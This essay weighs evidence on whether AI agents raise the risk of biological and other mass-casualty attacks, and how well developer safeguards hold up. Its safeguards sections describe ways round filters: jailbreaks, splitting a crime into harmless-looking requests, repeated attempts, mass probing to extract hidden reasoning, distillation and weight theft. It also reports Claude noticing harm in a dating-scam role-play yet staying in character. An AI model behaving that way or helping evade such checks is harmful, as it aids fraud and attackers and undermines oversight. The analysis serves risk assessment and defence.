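The best-known case for the other side comes from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), in which the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programmes, including the Soviet and American ones and Aum Shinrikyo's. She argued that a lack of expertise and good organisation had limited them more than a lack of materials or written information. Much of the necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and secrecy made it harder to share. On this view, even a model with all the published information would lack much of the know-how that made programmes succeed, because nobody wrote it down.

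Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest forms of biological misuse need only the basic skills. They add that these skills are not rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

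The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. In support of Jia and colleagues, more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or an AI model, although experts had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 94 per cent of participants did not complete the three central tasks, even with everything they needed in the room. Evidently, people can know many of the separate skills and still be unable to finish a project. The point about the large number of biology graduates is also weaker than it looks, because graduates who already have the skills need less help from AI with them.

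The two sides disagree partly because they trust different evidence. Those who worry rely on test scores, expert ratings of written plans, and conversations in which a model gives good advice. Sceptics give more weight to what people have managed to make and to the failures of well-funded programmes. A laboratory trial is useful because both sides have reason to accept it.

Some evidence suggests that the trial changed minds. Beforehand, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the central tasks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of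 biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's predictions.

The forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people to double. They presumably expected a much smaller increase in this likelihood because helping novices in a laboratory removes only one obstacle, and because some outbreaks would have nothing to do with novices or AI.

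The same METR article puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and recommends running such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so without repeats, the best laboratory evidence will describe models that have already been replaced.

### What developers found in 2026

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is a weaker claim than saying the models would help, but developers have made stronger claims in later assessments.

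Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though Anthropic found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

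Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, gave the same verdict "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore believes these models "could meaningfully help" an amateur with a known weapon, though this is a judgement rather than a measured success rate. The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from earlier models. Both could be right, since the models have improved and Anthropic tends to be cautious.

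Anthropic also tests whether its models help experts. In a trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans would have fully worked.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a newer exercise in which teams with Mythos 5.2 had 16 hours to work on two research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare earths. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by that estimate the teams worked about seven times as fast with the model.

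Yet no report from any model's exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. An expert using this model can therefore produce a plan much sooner, but the plan will probably still not be good. The speed estimate is also based on graders' opinions, since no comparison group did the same work without the model.

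Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but he doubts that this kind of testing would detect when a model crosses it. He wants Anthropic to state in advance what result would count as crossing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updated the threshold in August.

In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had found that models were getting better at answering biology questions but still had trouble completing a design task from start to finish.

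Nearly all the controlled evidence about laboratory work concerns novices. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. This is plausible, and if true, the Active Site trial tested the people whom AI helps least. The METR article says researchers should start designing trials with experts now, but warns that these trials will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before.

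### Laboratories that agents direct

Tacit knowledge would matter less if the plotter did not have to do the laboratory work. Companies and universities already use robots to handle liquids and run routine experiments, and some laboratories run experiments for paying customers. An agent could design an experiment, send instructions to such a laboratory, read the results and try again.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can now do some biological design work on their own, while earlier models could only explain to a person how to use the software. In early examples, an AI system has also planned experiments that people then carried out. GovAI treats a fully automated laboratory as a future possibility. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outperformed the median expert on tests of laboratory automation, which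 suggests that instructing the machines will not be the main obstacle.

Automation would weaken the sceptics' case by turning tacit skill into explicit instructions. A robot can't rely on the feel of a tool or a colleague's advice, so someone has to specify every movement. Once those instructions work, anyone with the same equipment can use them. They are stored in files that people can copy, which is also what makes software agents so easy to multiply.

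Even so, robots would not remove all the obstacles. An automated laboratory still needs materials, and its machines can't make cells grow faster, however many agents direct them. An attacker who used somebody else's laboratory would also risk the owners noticing what the experiment was for, a risk that a person working alone doesn't face. And most robots are built for routine work, not for the unusual failures that experts take years to learn to diagnose. Automation will probably help legitimate researchers long before it helps a lone attacker, but because of it, laboratory work may not remain a barrier for decades.

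### The scientists in Anthropic's report

The September 2026 report in which Anthropic described its hacking cases also describes five biological cases. Anthropic says it knows of no company that had previously published evidence of the possible misuse of its products for biological weapons. The report doesn't name the institutions or countries involved or claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

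In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One of them wanted help with a grant application for work at a military research institute that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later arranged for other companies' models to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

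In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. This work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help with data, study design and writing.

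In the third, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The last two had stated medical aims and concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. The filters blocked little of the work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

These cases show that trained scientists in state-supported programmes will hide their identities to use American models for research with military potential, but not that anyone made a weapon or planned an attack. Unlike Amodei's unskilled loner, the users had training, colleagues and, in some cases, apparent access to the necessary laboratories. If their governments wanted biological weapons, they could have pursued them without Claude, as the Soviet Union did with thousands of scientists, most of whom thought their research was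 basic or defensive.

The cases also don't measure uplift. Writing a grant application in an hour might save a scientist several weeks, but the experiments it proposes take as long as before. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

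## How many people would attempt mass killing if AI made it easy?

As far as anyone knows, nobody acting without a state's support has ever started an epidemic to kill vast numbers of people. That may be because it is so hard or because so few people want to do it. AI could remove the difficulty, so the argument's premise about motive (premise 5) depends on how much protection the rarity of that desire gives.

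### Ability and motive

Amodei builds on Joy. Large-scale destruction requires both the wish and the ability, and he suspects that people with one tend to lack the other. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers for no benefit to themselves. A disturbed loner may want to, but he can get a gun much more easily than a virologist's skills. If an AI agent supplied those skills, he could release a plague too.

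There have been exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who hated modern technology. He killed three people with home-made bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

Many terrorists are also fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's idea. He replies that if only skilled people can carry out a difficult attack, the successful attackers will be skilled, even if most people who want to kill are not. This is a good reply for complicated plots, but it wouldn't explain well-educated terrorists who use knives or cars.

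Even if the wish to kill is equally rare among skilled and unskilled people, giving the skills to a thousand times as many people produces a thousand times as many who have both the skills and the wish. One of them can be enough to carry out a mass killing, however many millions of others would never attempt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that terrorists could use AI for attacks "once within the exclusive domain of great powers".

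### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most general form by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need material that is very hard to produce, but physicists did not know in advance that they would. He thinks that if bombs had been this easy to make, many cities would have been destroyed, because in any large population a few people will do almost anything. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include hatred, revenge,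 extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen.

The danger depends on how easy success is and how much harm each success does. Suppose a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, since few groups would manage it and each would destroy one city at most. But if the same five people could make a disease that kills billions, one successful group would be enough to end civilisation, and he would expect that to happen within a few years.

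Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. He regards it as an open question whether a black ball exists, and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. The thought experiment makes a strong case that easily made bombs would be ruinous, but the case depends on assuming that nearly everyone can make one and that it nearly always works. Whether AI will bring about anything similar is a separate question.

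People could also cause a disaster by mistake. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) describes a scenario in which 500 people each have a "doomsday button" and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

### Three numbers

A simple model separates the points in dispute. Let *M* be the number of people able to make a serious attempt, *r* the share of them who try in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

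*M* × *r* × *s*

If attempts are independent and these numbers stay constant, the chance of at least one success in *T* years is

1 − *e*⁻ᴹʳˢᵀ

The table uses invented numbers. In each row, one able person in a million tries each year.

| People able to try (*M*) | Chance of success (*s*) | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% |
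| 100 million | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 1% |

The first row might describe a world in which only experts can attempt an attack. In the second, AI has made everyone else as capable as the experts, and the first successful attack will more likely than not come within a month. In the third, AI has led people to believe they can carry out an attack but has barely improved their chances of success, so the newcomers add no more risk than the experts already posed.

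So if ten thousand times as many people could try, the risk would not necessarily be ten thousand times higher. The conclusion depends on *r* and *s*, which are both poorly known. The evidence on *s* comes mostly from the laboratory trials and tests of how much AI helps novices, and the results are consistent with a wide range of values.

The first and third rows have the same risk but very different numbers of attempts. With only the experts, someone makes an attempt about once a century, so there might be no warning. With the newcomers, there are a hundred attempts a year, nearly all of them failures, and the police would surely notice some. That would give governments a reason to act, although later attackers might also learn from the failures.

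### What the published estimates assume

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a similar model to ask how long civilisations last. Sotos assumed that every attempt succeeds, so the median time until a civilisation ends depends only on *M* and *r*, and is about 0.7 / (*M* × *r*) years. To estimate *M*, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

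The median is 39 years if *r* is one in ten million a year, a rate Sotos cites from earlier work by Cooper, and 3,900 years if *r* is one in a billion. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those rates. The people Sotos counts are those who could use a civilisation-ending technique that nobody has yet described, so his result is better read as a warning about what would follow from such a discovery than as a forecast.

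Sotos also points out that a person who acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation has an *r* of 1. Averages taken from working scientists, who nearly all learned biology for other reasons, could be far too low for such people.

The most detailed estimate, from Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), covers only attacks in which one to five people engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti puts the present chance of this at 0.15 per cent a year. He then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. No trial has shown an effect of that size. In this scenario, the number of people able to make such a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an attack rises about sevenfold,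 to 1 per cent.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures average many years in which nothing happens with a rare year in which perhaps millions die. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave a similar median, 0.6 per cent a year with AI. But Righetti's own 90 per cent range for that figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the similar medians are little reason for confidence in the estimate.

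Righetti's assumptions about motive are almost the reverse of Amodei's. Among people who could make a virus, he estimates that 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million others. He doubles the last two rates in the AI scenario. Amodei would expect people who could make a virus only with AI's help to be more likely to try than the biologists. The difference may partly arise because people rarely attempt what they have no idea how to do. If so, unskilled people's past behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with an expert's help.

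This disagreement greatly affects the estimate. Multiplying Righetti's central figures gives about 1.4 per cent a year with AI, slightly more than his own simulation gives. The same calculation gives about 0.8 per cent if AI has no effect on motive, and about 8 per cent if the newcomers try as often as the biologists.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

There are few historical cases to test these numbers against. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. Righetti reports an estimate that it spent about $60 million, in today's money, on weapons of mass destruction. One member, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. The cult also tried to spray botulinum toxin. These biological efforts failed, and the cult used the nerve gas sarin in the subway instead.

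Aum Shinrikyo is strong evidence that some people with money, patience and scientific training want to kill on a vast scale, and that such people can fail. A modern AI agent might have found some of the cult's mistakes, but it is hard to say whether correcting them would have let the cult kill as many people as it wanted to.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are closer to Amodei's exception, the expert with a motive. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, had sent them, but he killed himself before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, a scientist with a career to lose was willing to use a biological weapon. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so even this was not an attempt to start an epidemic.

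Larger collections of cases show that interest in such weapons is rare but persistent. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other groups or individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 attempts succeeded. These success rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are easier to miss. Obtaining a weapon also falls far short of killing many people with it. Even with ordinary weapons, most terrorist attacks kill nobody. In the Global Terrorism Database, only about a quarter of attacks in Europe and a tenth of those in the United States caused any deaths.

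The absence of epidemics started by terrorists or lone attackers offers only limited reassurance. If 89,000 people, Righetti's present estimate, have had the ability to engineer a virus for ten years and none has tried, that is 890,000 person-years without an attempt. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on the yearly rate is about three divided by that number, or 3.4 in a million. Righetti's rates and the one in a million used in the table are all well below this limit, so we can't use the historical record to determine which is right. The record also provides no direct evidence about people who have never had the ability.

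### Why most groups hold back

Most terrorist groups have goals that mass killing would not achieve. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research by the political scientist James Piazza on groups with close ties to a local population. These groups depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy, and could lose all three by killing indiscriminately. A contagious disease would be an especially poor weapon for them because it could kill their own supporters.

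This restraint is probably fairly strong for a group that wants to govern a territory. It is much weaker for a cult that welcomes the end of the world, and a loner has no supporters to lose. Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it and Aum would probably have used them. So the research gives a good reason not to count every terrorist as a potential mass killer, but the argument is about the people this research leaves out.

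Amodei says the best objection to his own view is that people who could use biological weapons may choose not to. An epidemic might infect the person who started it. It cannot easily be aimed at particular enemies, and it would have little appeal to someone who fantasizes about dying in a gunfight. Even with an agent's help, the work could take months, and many disturbed people lack the patience for that.

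Amodei adds that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. Killers seem to copy one another, so a method can be available for years without many of them using it.

The need for patience excludes many potential attackers. In a survey that Righetti uses, experts and forecasters expected 85 per cent of successes among science graduates to come from those who worked for at least six months, so a person who gives up after a few weeks adds little to the risk. But one American study found that an average of 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest. Righetti notes that it is unclear how much they did in that time, but some evidently stick with a plan for years.

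Amodei responds to the objection by arguing that a loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do prepare patiently. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

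The reply is convincing if *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is high. If nine in ten attempts succeed, one determined person is very likely to be enough, but if only one in 100,000 does, it would take about 100,000 attempts to expect one success. Amodei's phrase therefore depends on AI solving the technical problem, the part of his case that laboratory evidence has not yet established.

Copying also makes the danger less predictable than the model suggests. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack in his "easy nukes" world, the idea would occur to many more people. If the same happened with disease, many years could pass with few attempts, followed by several close together. The rate of attempts before the first success would then not reliably predict the rate afterward.

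### Have easier means led to more attempts?

The evidence from past technologies is mixed. According to Kempkey and colleagues, decades of freely available bomb-making manuals did not lead to a surge in sophisticated attacks, because people still had to get materials, build the device and avoid the police. But Mexican cartels, which carried out only five drone attacks in 2020, carried out 107 the following year and 233 the year after that. In the first six months of 2023 alone there were 260.

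The most likely explanation is that a manual makes only one part of an attack easier, while a cheap drone makes the whole attack easier. Drones also suited what the cartels already wanted to do. An AI agent that only explained biology would help with one part of an attack, as a manual does. One that could also direct a laboratory and order supplies would help with much more of it, as a drone does, but it still wouldn't suit the aims of most criminals.

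The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups have become more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 reply to Bostrom, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Heavier weapons kill more people, but they need large support teams.

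This is a fair challenge to the claim that the trend is already visible. It is weaker evidence about the future, because an agent could do some of the support team's work and a disease can spread without a team. Proponents predict a break with the historical pattern, so they need evidence that AI will cause it.

The attacks in which people have used AI so far fit the historical pattern. Kempkey and colleagues cite a survey of cases from 2025 that includes a truck attack in New Orleans, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. Each attacker used AI while planning, but there is little evidence that it made the attacks deadlier. They had a new source of expert advice and still chose vehicles and explosives. But the models of 2025 were weaker than today's, and there are too few cases to show what the rarest attackers would do.

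### Could AI change how many people try?

So far *r* has been treated as independent of AI, but AI could change it, most simply by making success seem likely. Someone who has fantasised about an attack for years may begin to prepare once an agent tells him that his plan could work. Righetti assumes that AI would double the newcomers' rate, but this figure is a judgement. Kempkey and colleagues also think it likely that more capable agents will increase the number of attempts, mainly because people could try attacks that used to be beyond them. In the model, that would raise *M* rather than *r*. They stress that they are not estimating how large the increase would be.

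Plotters who need advice from other people may give themselves away, and agents could remove that safeguard. Many lone attackers talk even when they don't need help. Righetti cites studies in which between a fifth and a quarter of them revealed details of their plans, and another in which 76 per cent let something slip. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a plotter who asks an AI system instead can get detailed, patient answers without telling another person. This keeps his plans secret only if the developer isn't monitoring his conversations or if he runs the model himself.

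A chatbot that flatters a user might strengthen a grievance that a friend would have challenged. It might also argue with the user, calm him down or persuade him to get help, as a friend would. The same model could plausibly have both effects, on different people. The average effect would matter less than the effect on the very few people who might attempt a mass killing, and they are too rare for an ordinary experiment to include.

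If AI talked half of all would-be attackers out of trying, the expected number of successful attacks would fall by half. In the first row of the table, the rate would drop from one attack in a thousand years to one in two thousand, but in the second row there would still be five attacks a year.

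## Can safeguards keep capable agents from malicious users?

Developers can try to keep their models from helping people who want to commit mass murder. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". This is true of a single model that stays on its developer's computers, but a malicious user can choose among models and needs only one that is capable enough and poorly guarded.

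### What each layer can stop

The first layer of protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests. This stops people who ask openly, but the model can usually see only the conversation. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and in two weeks they chatted with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic reports that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few cases Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

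Filters are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such methods is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

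A filter can't detect a user's purpose, and a drug developer and a poisoner might send the same request. Anthropic concluded from its cases on venoms and toxins that filters alone cannot prevent the harms of advanced biology while allowing its benefits.

Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. Anthropic keeps Fable users' conversations for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests. Monitoring can end a campaign, as it did for the 832 banned accounts, but often only after some damage. It also depends on stored conversations. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude hid their conversations by using a service that stored none. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, some business customers can still use Fable 5.2 without having their conversations stored, until the company finishes a way to run its checks on data held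 in the customers' own systems.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get and give investigators a name. Anthropic can require a check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country the company doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. But checking the account holder's identity does little to stop someone who steals their key, as the French-speaking activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

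### One model under two names

The last layer gives the strongest version only to approved organisations. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products with the same price, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong filters for hacking and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

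For most work, the filters make little difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. The difference is much larger in hacking. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on a test called CyScenarioBench. Anthropic lists no score for Fable 5.2, but Fable 5 made no progress on that test and others in June, with its filters set to block requests outright. Nobody was trying to get round the filters in those tests.

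In normal use, Fable's filters pass flagged requests to an older model, usually Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. A malicious user therefore still gets help, though from a weaker model. Opus 5 drafted a grant application on the smallpox family of viruses in an hour.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it, found Anthropic's programme for security work much the same (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). Anthropic's published comparison includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench, although each company's models faced different tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies also release some models to selected partners first.

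Restricted release should stop nearly all strangers, including the disturbed loner Amodei describes. It is much weaker against insiders. For example, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have qualified for access.

### Many attempts, many pieces

Running agents in large numbers strains these layers in two ways. First, an attacker can divide a crime into innocent-looking jobs, as GTG-1002 did. A filter that examines one request at a time can miss the crime, just as the model can.

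The second is that a user can keep trying. In June 2026 someone reported a way round Fable 5's filters, the US government responded with export controls, and Fable and Mythos became unavailable. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they were back by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported method "in over 99% of cases". That would stop most people who try the method once, but if 1 per cent of attempts succeed, a user who can make 10,000 gets about a hundred answers.

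An AI lab has already used this approach, though to copy Claude and not for violence. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each made in a different way, to find which would get Claude to reveal reasoning it normally withholds. Anthropic says the vast majority failed. The lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

Failed attempts also expose the attacker. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of forbidden requests, the developer bans an account after ten blocks, and an attacker needs 20 forbidden answers. On average, the attacker gets one answer for every ten accounts, so he needs about 200 accounts. Someone working alone would have trouble opening that many unnoticed, but a large organisation might not. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

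The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If one method keeps working, only the first success is difficult, and the plotter's progress then depends on how soon the developer notices. A published blocking rate is therefore an incomplete measure of safety unless the developer also reports how long it takes to find and fix a failure.

### Large operations are easier to see

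A thousand agents working on one crime are likely to share something that investigators can find, such as a payment method, a network address or a set of instructions. The dating studio's agents sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each message looked harmless, but most of the accounts behind them used networks that Anthropic already associated with abuse. When Anthropic finds such accounts, it tries to trace them to one organisation and ban them together.

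This advantage is smallest for the deadliest kind of misuse. A person who wants expert advice on a biological weapon may need only one instance and a few weeks of conversation, and his account could look like a student's. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on filters to stop him, while they can also catch a fraudster or a hacker by the traffic his agents generate. This has led Anthropic to accept a very broad filter in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

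### Copied and stolen models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This is a normal way to build a cheaper model, but Anthropic says that seven Chinese labs have done it covertly with Claude since February 2026. It counted about 190 million exchanges from five of them between March and July, and attributes 151 million of those to Alibaba. It also says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, though Anthropic says it is highly confident in them.

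Copying Claude matters for misuse because the copy can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's filters and refusals. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) helped a model gain abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either.

Strong safeguards made a difference here. Zhipu, a lab known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempt to copy Mythos 5, which the public can't use. The hackers in the same report also used Anthropic's weaker models, and they still broke into dozens of organisations. Good safeguards seem to push malicious users towards the next best model, which protects the public only if that model is much worse.

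Stealing the model itself would be more serious than copying. A thief who took the trained parameters could run the model on their own computers, beyond the reach of filters and investigators. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make such theft harder.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so users can run it without stealing it and without the developer's filters, account monitoring or identity checks. The model's trained refusals remain after publication, but users can remove them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A developer could also leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. This safeguard should last longer, because a user would have to teach the model the missing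 knowledge as well as make it willing to help.

The remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

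The gap in hacking appears to be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor.

Even these figures may underestimate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of about four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

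Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group in June 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one will match it around the end of 2026. Copying may be one reason the lag is so short. Anthropic accuses seven labs of copying, including Moonshot and Zhipu, and says Zhipu targeted American models' hacking abilities shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. It is unclear how much the copying helped.

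### What the delay is worth

A restriction on closed models therefore delays the same ability becoming available without safeguards by roughly half a year. In Righetti's scenario, AI's help adds an estimated 12,000 expected deaths a year from engineered epidemics. On that rough figure, a six-month delay would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths, after which the risk would be as high as it would have been without the restriction. The delay is well worth having, but the deaths it prevents are a small part of the total if the danger lasts for decades.

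The delay helps more if others use it, for instance to repair software or prepare vaccines. It also serves as a warning, because approved organisations can find out what Mythos can do while most criminals have something weaker, and they know roughly when criminals will catch up.

Delaying access to a capable model protects less against a patient attacker. Someone who will work on a plan for five years, as some lone attackers have, can wait six months for a better model.

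### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two separate delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It was also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people want.

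Tying the release pause to better filters rather than a date is sensible, because filters don't improve on a schedule. The pause shows that Anthropic does not think its current filters are good enough for its next models. But models already on sale remain available, and the pause does not apply to anyone else.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With competitors this close, a delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage and does less to prevent misuse. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters three months later, malicious users are held back for only those three months.

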